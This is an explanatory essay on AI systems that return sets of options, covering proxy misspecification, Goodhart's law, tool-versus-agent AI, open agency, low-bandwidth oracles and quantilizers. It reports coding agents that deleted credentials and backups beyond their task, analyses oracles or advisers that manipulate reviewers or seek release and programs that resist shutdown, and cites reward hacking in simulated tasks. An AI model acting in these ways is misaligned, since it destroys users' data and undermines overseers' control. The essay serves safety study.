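# Set-valued outputs from AI systems as a safety design choice

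## What it means for an AI system to return a set of options

An AI system that chooses among options usually scores each option and returns the one with the highest score. A route planner built this way returns the fastest route, and an image classifier returns the most likely label. A set-valued output contains several options instead of one, such as every route within five minutes of the fastest or every label that fits the picture. A person, a random draw or a second program must still pick one option from the set.

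The score is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what people want, which nobody can measure directly. Developers build such proxies from human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how trained models exploit their scores. Misspecification is a difference between the proxy objective and what people want. Some differences are harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no ranking and therefore no choice. Misspecification becomes a problem when the proxy ranks options in the wrong order, especially when it ranks a harmful option first. A system that returns only its top option will then return the harmful one every time. A system that returns a set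 also gives the chooser other options, but whether that lowers the risk depends on which options are in the set and how the chooser picks.

### Three reasons to return a set

Every option in an acceptable set has passed a stated test, such as a minimum score or a safety rule. Designers want such sets for different reasons, and how a set should be handled depends on the reason.

Sometimes only one option is right and the system cannot determine which. For example, a classifier may return both "wolf" and "husky" for a photograph of one animal, meaning that it could be either. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this kind of set as incomplete information about a single truth, since the candidates exclude one another and the set contains only those still possible.

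Sometimes several options are good enough. If any of four trains will get a traveller to a meeting on time, a system can list all four, and its list does not express uncertainty. Decision theorists call settling for a good-enough option satisficing. *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency* (2021) has terms for the difference between this case and that of the wolf and the husky. A disjunctive set describes an object that is only partly known, while a conjunctive set is a collection whose members all really belong to it, as the four trains do.

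Sometimes no option is best. One job may pay more while another leaves more time for the children, and the person deciding may have no scale on which to weigh the two. Some philosophers call this parity. From outside, it is hard to distinguish from ignorance of a ranking that does exist. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses whether a missing ranking shows an "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence", and gives an example of why the answer matters. Suppose we know only that, of three options a, b and c, nothing ranks above a. If a complete ranking exists and we have not seen all of it, then a beats b and c. If some options have no ranking between them, we can conclude only that neither b nor c beats a.

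All of these sets look like the same short list on a screen. More data can narrow the list of animals to one, but it will not settle the choice between the jobs, and the traveller choosing a train doesn't need it. Picking a train at random does no harm, while picking at random between wolf and husky gives the wrong answer half the time on average.

### An example: freeing disk space

For example, somebody asks an AI system to free space on a full disk. The system scores five plans by how much space they free and how quickly. The score does not reflect that the backups are the only copies of some files. The right-hand column shows each plan's actual value to the owner, in invented numbers on the same scale.

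| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 100 | −1,000 |
| Compress logs | 90 | 80 |
| Move archives | 85 | 70 |
| Clear caches | 75 | 85 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A system that returns only the highest-scoring plan deletes the backups. If it instead returns every plan that scores at least 70, the set contains four plans, including deleting the backups, and the outcome depends on how one is chosen. A random draw deletes the backups only one time in four, but the average result, about −191, is still far worse than leaving the disk alone. A second program that picks the highest-scoring plan deletes them every time, so returning a set makes no difference. A person who knows that the backups are the only copies may well avoid that plan, but someone who sees only that it "frees the most space" may not.

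Moving the threshold does not help much, because it relies on the same scores, which rate the harmful plan too highly. At a threshold of 95, only the harmful plan remains, and at zero, a random draw still does harm one time in five. Filtering out that plan requires a test that does not depend on the score. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that designers treat matters such as privacy, legality and severe safety risk as constraints, and let the system pursue softer preferences only among the options that satisfy them. If no option passes, or if the system cannot establish which constraints apply, it should ask, refuse or escalate. A rule against deleting the only copy of a file would remove the backup plan whatever its score. However, someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and a designer who had done so could have included it in the score.

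The example is simple but realistic. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents (programs that run commands on a computer by themselves) to tidy a directory of five files. Two files were trash, and one was the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that wording that stresses tidiness or a shortage of space leads agents to treat backups as clutter. A similar loss happened at a real company, PocketOS, in April 2026. According to its founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, an agent sent one command that erased the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume.

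Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured the problem on a larger scale, with 2,208 variants of 69 operations tasks. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. They do show that agents tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and go ahead.

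Handing the choice to a person does not solve the problem by itself. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of the permission prompts they see. Approving a single action is a different task from choosing among four, but a tired person can select the first option as easily as they can approve a prompt.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

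A designer who knows how wrong the proxy can be can work out how wide the set should be. Let P(x) be the proxy score of an option x and V(x) its true value, on the same scale, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every option. Let t be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true value.

The best option can then score at most 2e below the top:

P(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(t) − e ≥ P(t) − 2e.

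The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b is truly the best option. The set of all options that score within 2e of the top therefore always contains b. In the disk example, the proxy is off by at most 15 on every plan except deleting the backups. A designer who set e to 15 would return every plan within 30 points of the top, which gives the threshold of 70. The set contains the best plan, clearing the caches, even though that plan has the lowest score of the four.

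The same assumption also limits the damage from returning only the top option:

V(t) ≥ P(t) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e.

So the single answer loses at most 2e against the best, a result that Sienicki and Sienicki prove in the same way. The set has no such protection for all its members. Its worst member w may score 2e below the top and be worth e less than its score, while the best option is worth e more than its own:

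V(w) ≥ P(w) − e ≥ P(t) − 3e ≥ P(b) − 3e ≥ V(b) − 4e.

If e is 15, the top-scoring option might score 100 and be worth 115, while another member of the set might score 70 and be worth 55. Their worth then differs by 60, or 4e, and returning only the top-scoring option would have given the best one.

Returning a set guarantees that the best option is included, but it doubles the worst possible loss. A chooser who knows something the proxy leaves out can use the set to do better than the single answer, while a careless chooser can do worse.

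The same arithmetic applies to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly tries several options, sees noisy rewards and has to find the best one. The algorithm in *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (2026) keeps a set of surviving options and an error radius around each estimate. It drops an option when its estimate is more than two radii below the leader's, because their ranges then no longer overlap. As long as each estimate is within one radius of the true value, the algorithm never drops the best option, and it drops every option that is more than four radii worse. The set also shrinks over time, because running about four times as many trials halves the radius. More trials do not reduce misspecification in this way, because deleting the backups scores 100 every time.

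### Goodhart's law

All of this depends on the claim holding "for any option", which is hard to justify. A designer can compare the proxy with people's judgement on the options that come up in testing, but the highest-scoring options may be of a kind that never came up. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. They argue that an error that looks small on the tested cases may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches.

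The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind it. Regressional Goodhart results from noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height gets a team that plays less well than its height suggests, because height and skill are only loosely linked. Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measure doesn't affect the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents manipulate the measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores leads outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated.

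The set of options within 2e of the top handles ordinary noise well, because e describes noise of limited size. Extremal Goodhart breaks the assumption that the error is limited, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this failure can be invisible as long as the search is weak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an illustration from language model training. If longer answers were always better in the examples a scoring model learned from, the model will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In the paper's experiments, harder optimisation against the proxy first raised and then lowered the score from a second model that stood in for the truth.

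*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when to expect this, using a very simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the law has only a weak effect. If large errors are common enough, and more common than large true values, then the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so options with higher scores tend to be worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that when two quantities of this heavy-tailed sort add up to something very large, one of them is usually enormous and the other ordinary. Because large errors are the more common of the two here, an extremely high score is most likely due to a large error.

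*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes using the expected true value of an option, given that the option scores above some threshold. This measure fits set-valued outputs exactly, because it is the average true value of a random draw from the acceptable set. In the benign regime, raising the threshold still improves the average draw. In the weak regime, raising it ends up achieving nothing. In the strong regime, raising it makes the average draw worse. The scores alone are not enough to determine which regime a system is in, so a set with a high minimum score may be more dangerous than one with a modest minimum. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the good-enough options, are a response to this problem.

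The disk example has the same structure. Tests on the four ordinary plans would put e at 15, and the guarantee would look sound but be false, because the error for the backups is 1,100. A designer who knew that and set e to 1,100 would have to return every plan within 2,200 points of the top. That includes all five plans, so the set would be useless. Even a correct limit covers only the value it refers to, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that it does not establish safety if the evaluation behind it omits a critical constraint.

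### What to ask of any set-valued system

A set can be wrong because it includes a harmful option or because it omits the right one. The harm from an omission depends on whether the set is binding, meaning the person must choose from it, or advisory, meaning they may choose something else. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both arrangements on people who labelled images. When a binding set lacks the right label, the person is certain to answer wrongly. With an advisory set they can still answer correctly, but the result depends on how well they judge when to ignore the set. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines the harm from binding sets precisely, noting that someone can fail with the set on a case they would have got right alone. In the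 disk example, a binding set of four plans rules out doing nothing.

To judge such a system, we need to answer five questions. Who or what defines "acceptable"? In the disk example, a programmer chose 70, but the standard could also come from a doctor, a legal rule, or conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how large a set should be. How does the system find the options that pass? Checking five plans is easy, but a game can have more strategies than any computer could list. Who chooses from the set? What does that person or system know that the proxy leaves out? What happens when the set is wrong, in either of the two ways?

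Many studies report coverage, which is how often the set contains the right option or at least one of the best, and set size, which is the number of options returned. Neither measures harm. The disk set, for example, covers the best plan and has only four options, but one of them destroys the backups.

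## Advisers that list plans for a person to choose from

An AI system can show its options to a person and take no action itself. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed this as a general way to make very capable AI safer. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Institute, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute held that people must give such an AI the right goals before they switch it on. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could, and he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

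### Tool AI

Karnofsky's alternative works like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change some settings to see another. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and a system that acts by itself an agent.

An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a body of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that would score highly on P. Karnofsky's example of such a list was IBM's Watson, which became famous on the quiz show Jeopardy! and could also display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

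P is a proxy objective, and the list is an advisory set. In the disk example, such a tool would put "delete the backups" at the top of the list, and the owner's knowledge would be the only safeguard.

Karnofsky expected such systems to be feasible because nearly all software scores actions and carries one out in separate steps, so a programmer can leave out the second. He also saw no reason for a tool's reports to mislead, since its instructions are to calculate and report, not to maximize P. It might still make ordinary errors, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first.

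Some people had objected to Karnofsky that scoring options well may require collecting data, which is itself an action. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what it would collect and why, and people can let it collect more on its own as they learn which steps work.

### Whether a reader can judge the plans

Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a short program that loops over all possible actions, scores the predicted outcome of each and reports the action with the highest score. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), who worked at the Institute, answered that this proposal is simple only when stated in English. He counted four parts that the sketch left unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching for plans and explaining the result.

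The search matters because no program can check every plan. Even for routes, fast methods may guarantee only a path within a known factor of the best. Yudkowsky's harder example was Rubik's cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. A list of "high-scoring actions" therefore contains only those the search found, and an excellent plan can be missing.

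Explaining the result is harder still. If someone asks a chess program why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A designer could require that people be able to understand the plan, but then the program also has to select explanations, and it needs a score for them. If the score rewards explanations that lead to a good outcome, a false explanation may score best when believing it makes the user do the right thing. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem, because the program can still choose among true statements for their effect on the reader.

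In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned that a list of plans might not include an acceptable one. In his example, someone asks a very capable tool to prevent human suffering. An optimist would expect it to return two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and people to pick the second. Armstrong expected something more like killing everyone with plagues, then with nuclear weapons, then with nanobots, followed by a similar series of lobotomies. If one harmful plan scores too highly on P, the measure used to rank plans, its variants probably do too, and they fill the top of the list.

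Armstrong granted that such a list would still be useful, because people would see that P was wrong and could correct it. But real plans would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, without such clear labels, so the reader would have to rely on the program's summary of where those steps lead. People also can't choose the best way of summarising by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. They can test the program on toy problems and check a few summaries by hand, which Armstrong thought better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

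One reader objected that Armstrong assumed a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect, whereas people can follow the reasoning of many existing programs. Another answered that most machine learning methods were already hard to inspect, apart from a few simple ones. That answer is stronger now, because large neural networks are harder to inspect than the programs the two were discussing.

The discussion under Armstrong's post showed that much of the disagreement about manipulation depends on what P measures. P could measure what would happen if people carried out a plan, in which case a persuasive description would not raise the score. But if P measures what happens after the list appears on the screen, the wording and selection of plans both affect the score, and the program can act on the world through the list it composes. Armstrong imagined the extreme case, a list with a single option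 so attractive that nobody turns it down. He also pointed out that a plan people would abandon halfway achieves little, so the highest-scoring plans would be those that people don't want to stop until it is too late.

Karnofsky clearly had the first kind of score in mind. But if developers train an adviser on which of its suggestions users accept, they give it the second kind, even though it only makes suggestions.

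### Competition from agents

Even a good adviser is of little use if people prefer systems that act without asking. Karnofsky considered that someone might build an agent to gain power quickly. He replied that such a person would ignore safety theory anyway, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

Convenience also adds pressure to let software act without human approval. Yudkowsky noted that a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's. People notice software that prompts them for a decision, but most software runs without human advice because getting it would take too much effort or add too little.

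Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* made this into a general prediction, with an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that the slowest step limits how much a process can be sped up. If a person accounts for a share s of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the decision at most 1/s times as fast. For example, when a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As programs get faster, the gain from removing the person grows.

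On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can act, because it can then choose which data to study, how long to calculate and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by limiting itself to communication, so an agent with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about capability and doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools, because the extra actions open to an agent include harmful ones.

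Gwern's best historical example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs but still improved the results by picking among several moves the programs suggested. Around 2007, as the programs improved, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

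However, chess is a favourable case for removing the person. The program's goal is to win, which is exactly what the player wants, so a player weaker than the program has little to add. Someone choosing among plans for a hospital or a company may know things that the proxy leaves out, and that knowledge keeps some value even as the program gets better at maximising the proxy. But they may lose the habit of using it. Gwern argues, without measuring it, that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, which fits that pattern.

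By 2023 some observers thought Gwern was winning the argument. In the discussion under *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like chatbots, which only produce text, but observed that developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could because there was money in it. Karnofsky had once guessed that the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unworried about the risks, but he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that getting to know the field had changed his view.

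The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the economic argument, at least in programming. When Meta released its own coding agent in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the field, called it further evidence that a model's most important trait is now its ability to carry out long sequences of actions with software tools. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who estimated that Claude Code alone was writing 4 per cent of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, and forecast more than 20 per cent by the end of 2026. These numbers cover one kind of work, and a person may still review a commit before anyone uses it. They also don't show whether agents learn better than tools.

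Karnofsky was right that scoring plans can be separated from acting on them, but users can join the two again. A language model that prints commands is a tool while a person reads them, and it becomes part of an agent as soon as someone connects it to a program that runs them. The tool is safe only as long as no user makes that connection.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, also at Oxford, proposes delegating more of the work without handing all of it to one agent. The work is divided among separate roles, as in an organisation. He has large, slow projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble when driving a car or playing a board game.

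Suppose a company wants a factory. Its managers write a prompt describing the goal, the budget and other constraints. Several generative models each write different plans. Other models critique the plans, compare them and predict how each would turn out, which helps the managers choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline. Independent monitors check the results as they come in, and the managers revise the plan if something goes wrong.

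This arrangement limits the damage that any single system can do, because the model that writes a plan does not carry it out, and a mistake in an early step can be found before the next one begins. It also addresses part of Armstrong's worry about summaries, since the plan has to state its actions in a form that the system carrying it out can read. In a later comment, Drexler accepted that people may be unable to follow the messages that models exchange while they develop a plan, as long as they can read the plan itself. But a person who understands every instruction, such as one to send a particular email to a politician, may still be unable to predict the effects.

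Drexler allows the same large model to fill several of the roles he describes, which makes it harder to get the variety he relies on. Two copies of one model will tend to overlook the same problems, and language models asked for several answers often give similar ones.

In the first long exchange under the post, a commenter doubted that such an organisation could react fast enough to stop a hostile AI, or compete commercially with a single agent. Another replied that the critics can be AI models too. The reply argued that a system could query 10 to 20 of them for each decision and still respond in real time, and that a company liable for failures would find the extra computing worth paying for. This version is faster because AI models judge the plans against a model of what people prefer, instead of a person choosing one, but that human choice was the safeguard Karnofsky relied on.

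The same commenter objected that an organisation can go wrong even if every part of it behaves well, for instance if its parts compete for larger budgets. The reply was that a deceptive model runs a high risk of exposure, because its answer will differ from those of the many other models asked the same question, and people will stop using it. This check works only if the models don't fail in the same way.

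The commenter also asked what the model adds beyond giving an organisation AI tools, which many already do. Neither the post nor the replies settles this. Another reader called for a proper technical comparison with single agents, which will probably have many components as well. Drexler argues from the structure of large projects and reports no experiments, so the case for the model depends on how independent its parts are in practice.

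### Lists that people write

In the proposals so far, the AI writes the options and a person picks one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines the reverse, in which people write the options and the AI picks. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could write would get people to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. If the oracle can write whatever it likes, it will send that message.

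Their low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it has to pick from a list of answers that people have checked beforehand. The list is a binding set, with the AI as chooser. It may contain only "yes" and "no", or it may contain the names of companies, with the question of which company's shares will do best over the next week. For that question, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

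where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the final rank of the company that the oracle named. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

The low-bandwidth oracle's safety comes from how little it can express. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and 10 bits for a list of 1,024 companies. Ten bits are too few to encode a persuasive speech. A tool AI that writes five detailed plans may send its reader thousands of words, while the reader's choice sends back little more than 2 bits. With the low-bandwidth oracle, most of the information goes from the person to the AI instead.

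The oracle's reward has to depend only on the current question. Otherwise, the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. The same problem can arise with two oracles. If 5 bits is the longest message that people consider safe, they might ask one oracle for the first half of a 10-bit answer and another for the second half. Each half would come from a safe list, but the combined message might be dangerous. People can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first answer before they ask for the second.

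Announcing an answer can also make it true. If the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. The design therefore suits questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, described another way this approach can fail. Suppose one plan on the list would stop a hostile AI that is about to appear. If that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different plan. So the people who write the list need to consider what would happen if they acted on each answer, as well as whether the answer is safe to read.

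Limiting the oracle to a list of answers makes it less useful. As Armstrong says in the contest, people can't ask whatever they like or talk an unclear question through with it. They can still use it without defining success in advance. To choose among a million research projects, for example, they could have the oracle name one, fund it alongside another picked at random, and reward the oracle if they judge a year later that its project did better. But the oracle can never suggest a project that isn't on the list. The owner of the full disk could list harmless ways to free space and leave out deleting the backups, but would never learn of a method they hadn't thought of.

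### How many harmful plans a reviewer catches

Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. A calculation with invented numbers can make part of that gain precise.

Suppose that each plan has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A reviewer spots 80 per cent of harmful plans and never rejects a good one. If the system offers one plan and the reviewer can veto it, harm occurs when the plan is harmful and the reviewer misses it:

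0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0 per cent.

Without a review, the figure would be 10 per cent, so a single plan with a veto already removes four-fifths of the risk.

Now the system offers five plans, and the reviewer strikes out the ones that look harmful and picks at random from the rest. Any given plan survives if it is good (90 per cent) or harmful but missed (2 per cent). The share of survivors that are harmful is

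0.02 / 0.92 = 2.2 per cent.

The result is slightly worse than with a single plan, because a reviewer with one plan does nothing in 8 per cent of cases, while at least one of five plans almost always passes review. If the reviewer asked for a new plan after each veto, the single-plan figure would also be 2.2 per cent. A longer list makes the reviewer more likely to have a plan to act on, but it doesn't make the choice safer.

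A random pick is also a generous assumption, as people choose the plan that looks best. Suppose that a harmful plan which escapes detection always looks best, perhaps because it promises the most and its cost is hidden. Harm then occurs whenever at least one of the five is harmful and missed:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent.

That is almost as bad as carrying out a single plan with no review at all.

However, comparing plans may help the reviewer notice problems. If four plans leave the backups alone and one deletes them, the reviewer is more likely to question the deletion than if they saw only that plan. If comparison raises detection from 80 to 95 per cent, a random pick ends in harm about 0.55 per cent of the time, roughly a quarter of the single-plan risk.

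| Plans offered | Harmful plans spotted | How the reviewer picks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | Accepts or vetoes | 2.0% |
| Five | 80% | At random among survivors | 2.2% |
| Five | 80% | Missed harmful plan looks best | 9.6% |
| Five | 95% | At random among survivors | 0.55% |
| Five | 95% | Missed harmful plan looks best | 2.5% |

In the last row, better detection does not fully make up for the harmful plan's appeal. Comparing plans would have to raise the detection rate to about 96 per cent for five plans to be as safe as one.

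The plans also have to differ in ways that matter. Suppose the system misunderstands the request 10 per cent of the time, which makes all five plans harmful, and that otherwise none of them is. A reviewer who judges each plan separately will miss at least one harmful plan in 67 per cent of the bad cases, so the overall risk is 6.7 per cent. A reviewer who recognises the shared flaw in one plan may recognise it in all of them, which would bring the risk back to 2.0 per cent, the same as for a single plan. Comparing the plans can't reveal the flaw, since they all share it. Armstrong's list of plagues and nuclear weapons has the same problem, except that its flaw is obvious. In either case the reviewer should reject every plan, which a binding set would not allow.

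Independence matters just as much among reviewers. In the single-plan case, adding a second critic that catches 80 per cent of what the first one missed reduces the risk from 2.0 to 0.4 per cent. Adding a copy of the first critic leaves the risk at 2.0 per cent, because the copy misses the same things. The risk with Drexler's critics lies between these two figures, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

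A list designed to steer the reviewer is more dangerous than the table suggests, because the system may have considered far more plans than it shows. Suppose it generates 50 plans and displays the five that the reviewer will find most attractive. If missed harmful plans always look best, the chance that at least one is on the list is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. If the system instead drew the five at random, the risk would fall back to 9.6 per cent. The reviewer sees five plans in either case and can't tell which risk applies.

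## Picking at random from the good-enough options: quantilizers

A random draw can limit a system's influence over the result, and some designs make the whole decision by random draw. These designs start from satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon set out in 1956. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a satisficer as an AI system that takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. People do this when they rent the first flat that is dry and within their budget.

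A person who takes the first acceptable flat usually gets an ordinary one, but a machine may search in a different order. The rule "take any option above the threshold" also allows the most extreme option. A trading program that must earn at least 5 per cent could do so by crashing the market. A modest target doesn't remove the danger if the program must be nearly certain of reaching it, because the program could raise its chances by preventing people from switching it off. A satisficer might also build a second program that maximises the score, since that is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

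### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to their base probabilities.

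A quantilizer imitates people when q is 100 per cent, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people would ever take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the design as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. In one of its examples, a maximiser told to reduce cancer rates might spread another fatal disease so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People almost never try that, so the base distribution gives it a tiny probability and a quantilizer rarely picks it. For the same reason, a quantilizer would rarely build a maximiser to do its work.

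### The limit on expected cost

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. Actions above it have Q(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off may get less. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

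Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of imitating the base distribution. The expected cost of a 10 per cent quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of imitation, and that of a 1 per cent quantilizer at most a hundred times. The designer doesn't have to know what the costs are, only that they are tolerable under the base distribution.

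If 1 base action in 10,000 is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000 at q = 10 per cent and 1 in 100 at q = 1 per cent. The chance reaches these limits when every catastrophic action scores highly enough to be in the top fraction q.

No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action a probability above D(a)/q, it would exceed the limit when that action was the only costly one. A rule that respects the limit for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Such a rule scores highest by giving the top-scoring actions their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

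To see how a designer might choose q, suppose that the scores of base actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 1 base action in 10,000 causes a catastrophe that takes 10,000 points off the true value. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, and the expected loss from catastrophes is at most 1/q.

| Fraction q | Highest chance of catastrophe | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
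|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 75 | 73 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 85 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99.5 | −0.5 |

A q of roughly 14 per cent gives the best guarantee, about 86. If a catastrophe subtracted a million points instead, the best q would be 100 per cent, which is imitation, and even that would guarantee only −50, which is worse than doing nothing.

The average score keeps rising as q shrinks, even after the guaranteed value has collapsed. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q seems to improve results until the system suddenly fails. Tests may not reveal the danger in time. If each run has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, 50 trial runs would all go well about 60 per cent of the time.

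### What happens when someone else picks

The guarantee depends on the random draw. If a catastrophic action ranks first, as in the disk example, a program that picks the highest-scoring option will take that action every time, and so will a person who trusts the score.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this applies to any rule that settles on a single action. When there are very many actions, people take each one with a probability close to zero, so always choosing the same one multiplies its probability almost without limit. Systems that add a score for success to a score for resembling human behaviour, then pick the action with the highest total, have no guarantee either.

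A designer who wants a person to choose can keep part of the guarantee by generating the options at random. Suppose a program draws 100 actions from the base distribution and keeps the ten with the highest scores. If it picks one of the ten at random, the expected harm is at most ten times the base level, because the total harm from the ten cannot exceed the total from all 100. If a person picks instead, the limit is a hundred times the base level, because the one action they choose could account for all the harm in the 100. In the example, this raises the highest possible chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which covers the worst case, where the list misleads the person into always picking the most harmful option.

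### Where the base distribution comes from

Designers usually have to estimate the base distribution from records of what people did, and these records must show people avoiding the harms that the score leaves out. If traders in the records often take reckless risks, a quantilizer multiplies those risks.

Quantilizers are unsuitable for some situations even when the records are good. MIRI's summary mentions those where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose half of all ordinary actions gain 100 points, the other half lose 100, and the score ranks the bad half first. Imitation breaks even on average, but a 50 per cent quantilizer loses 100 points every time. It is still within its limit, which allows expected losses to double, here from 50 to 100, and does not count the gains given up.

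Carey worked out how the best choice depends on the kind of error in the score. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may greatly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a known amount. In the example above, letting the score underrate actions by up to 10 points reduces the guaranteed value at q = 10 per cent from 85 to −5, while imitation still guarantees 49. If the score can overrate actions only by a known amount but may underrate them without limit, either imitation or the top-scoring action gives the best guarantee. If neither error has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

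Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a program could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The program that maximised the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
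- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalised.

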